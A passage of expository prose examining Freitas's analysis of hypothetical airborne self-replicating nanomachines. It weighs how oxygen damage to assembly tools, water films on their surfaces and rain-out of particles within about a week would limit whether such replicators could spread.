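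Oxygen threatens the tools more than the shell. Freitas notes that diamond burns in air only at about 600 to 800 °C, so the finished carbon would be safe at ordinary temperatures. But a bare radical on the end of a tool would react with the first oxygen molecule that touched it. Sealing the tools inside would only partly protect them, because the machine would make oxygen itself whenever it split carbon dioxide, about 9 billion molecules for each copy. If one in a million of these leaked into the assembly chamber, 9,000 molecules could each ruin a tool or a part. The machine would need to split carbon dioxide in one chamber and build in another, and pass the carbon between them in a form that kept the oxygen out.

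A film of water on the surface could block the gas-binding sites or make machines stick together. Particles of this size also act as seeds for cloud droplets if water wets them. Freitas wanted his clean-up robots to have water-repellent surfaces for this reason, and aerovores would need them too. But a binding site that has to catch water vapour to get hydrogen cannot repel water completely.

Freitas's settling time of 16 years applies only to still air. Rain and snow usually remove particles of this size from the lower atmosphere in about a week. This would do little to stop a machine that doubled every hour, since almost all of its descendants would copy themselves many times before they fell. But if each machine stays up for an average of seven days, a population that takes more than about five days to double will shrink. An airborne replicator a hundred times slower than Freitas's would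 double in a little over three days, so it could still spread, but one that was two hundred times slower would die out.
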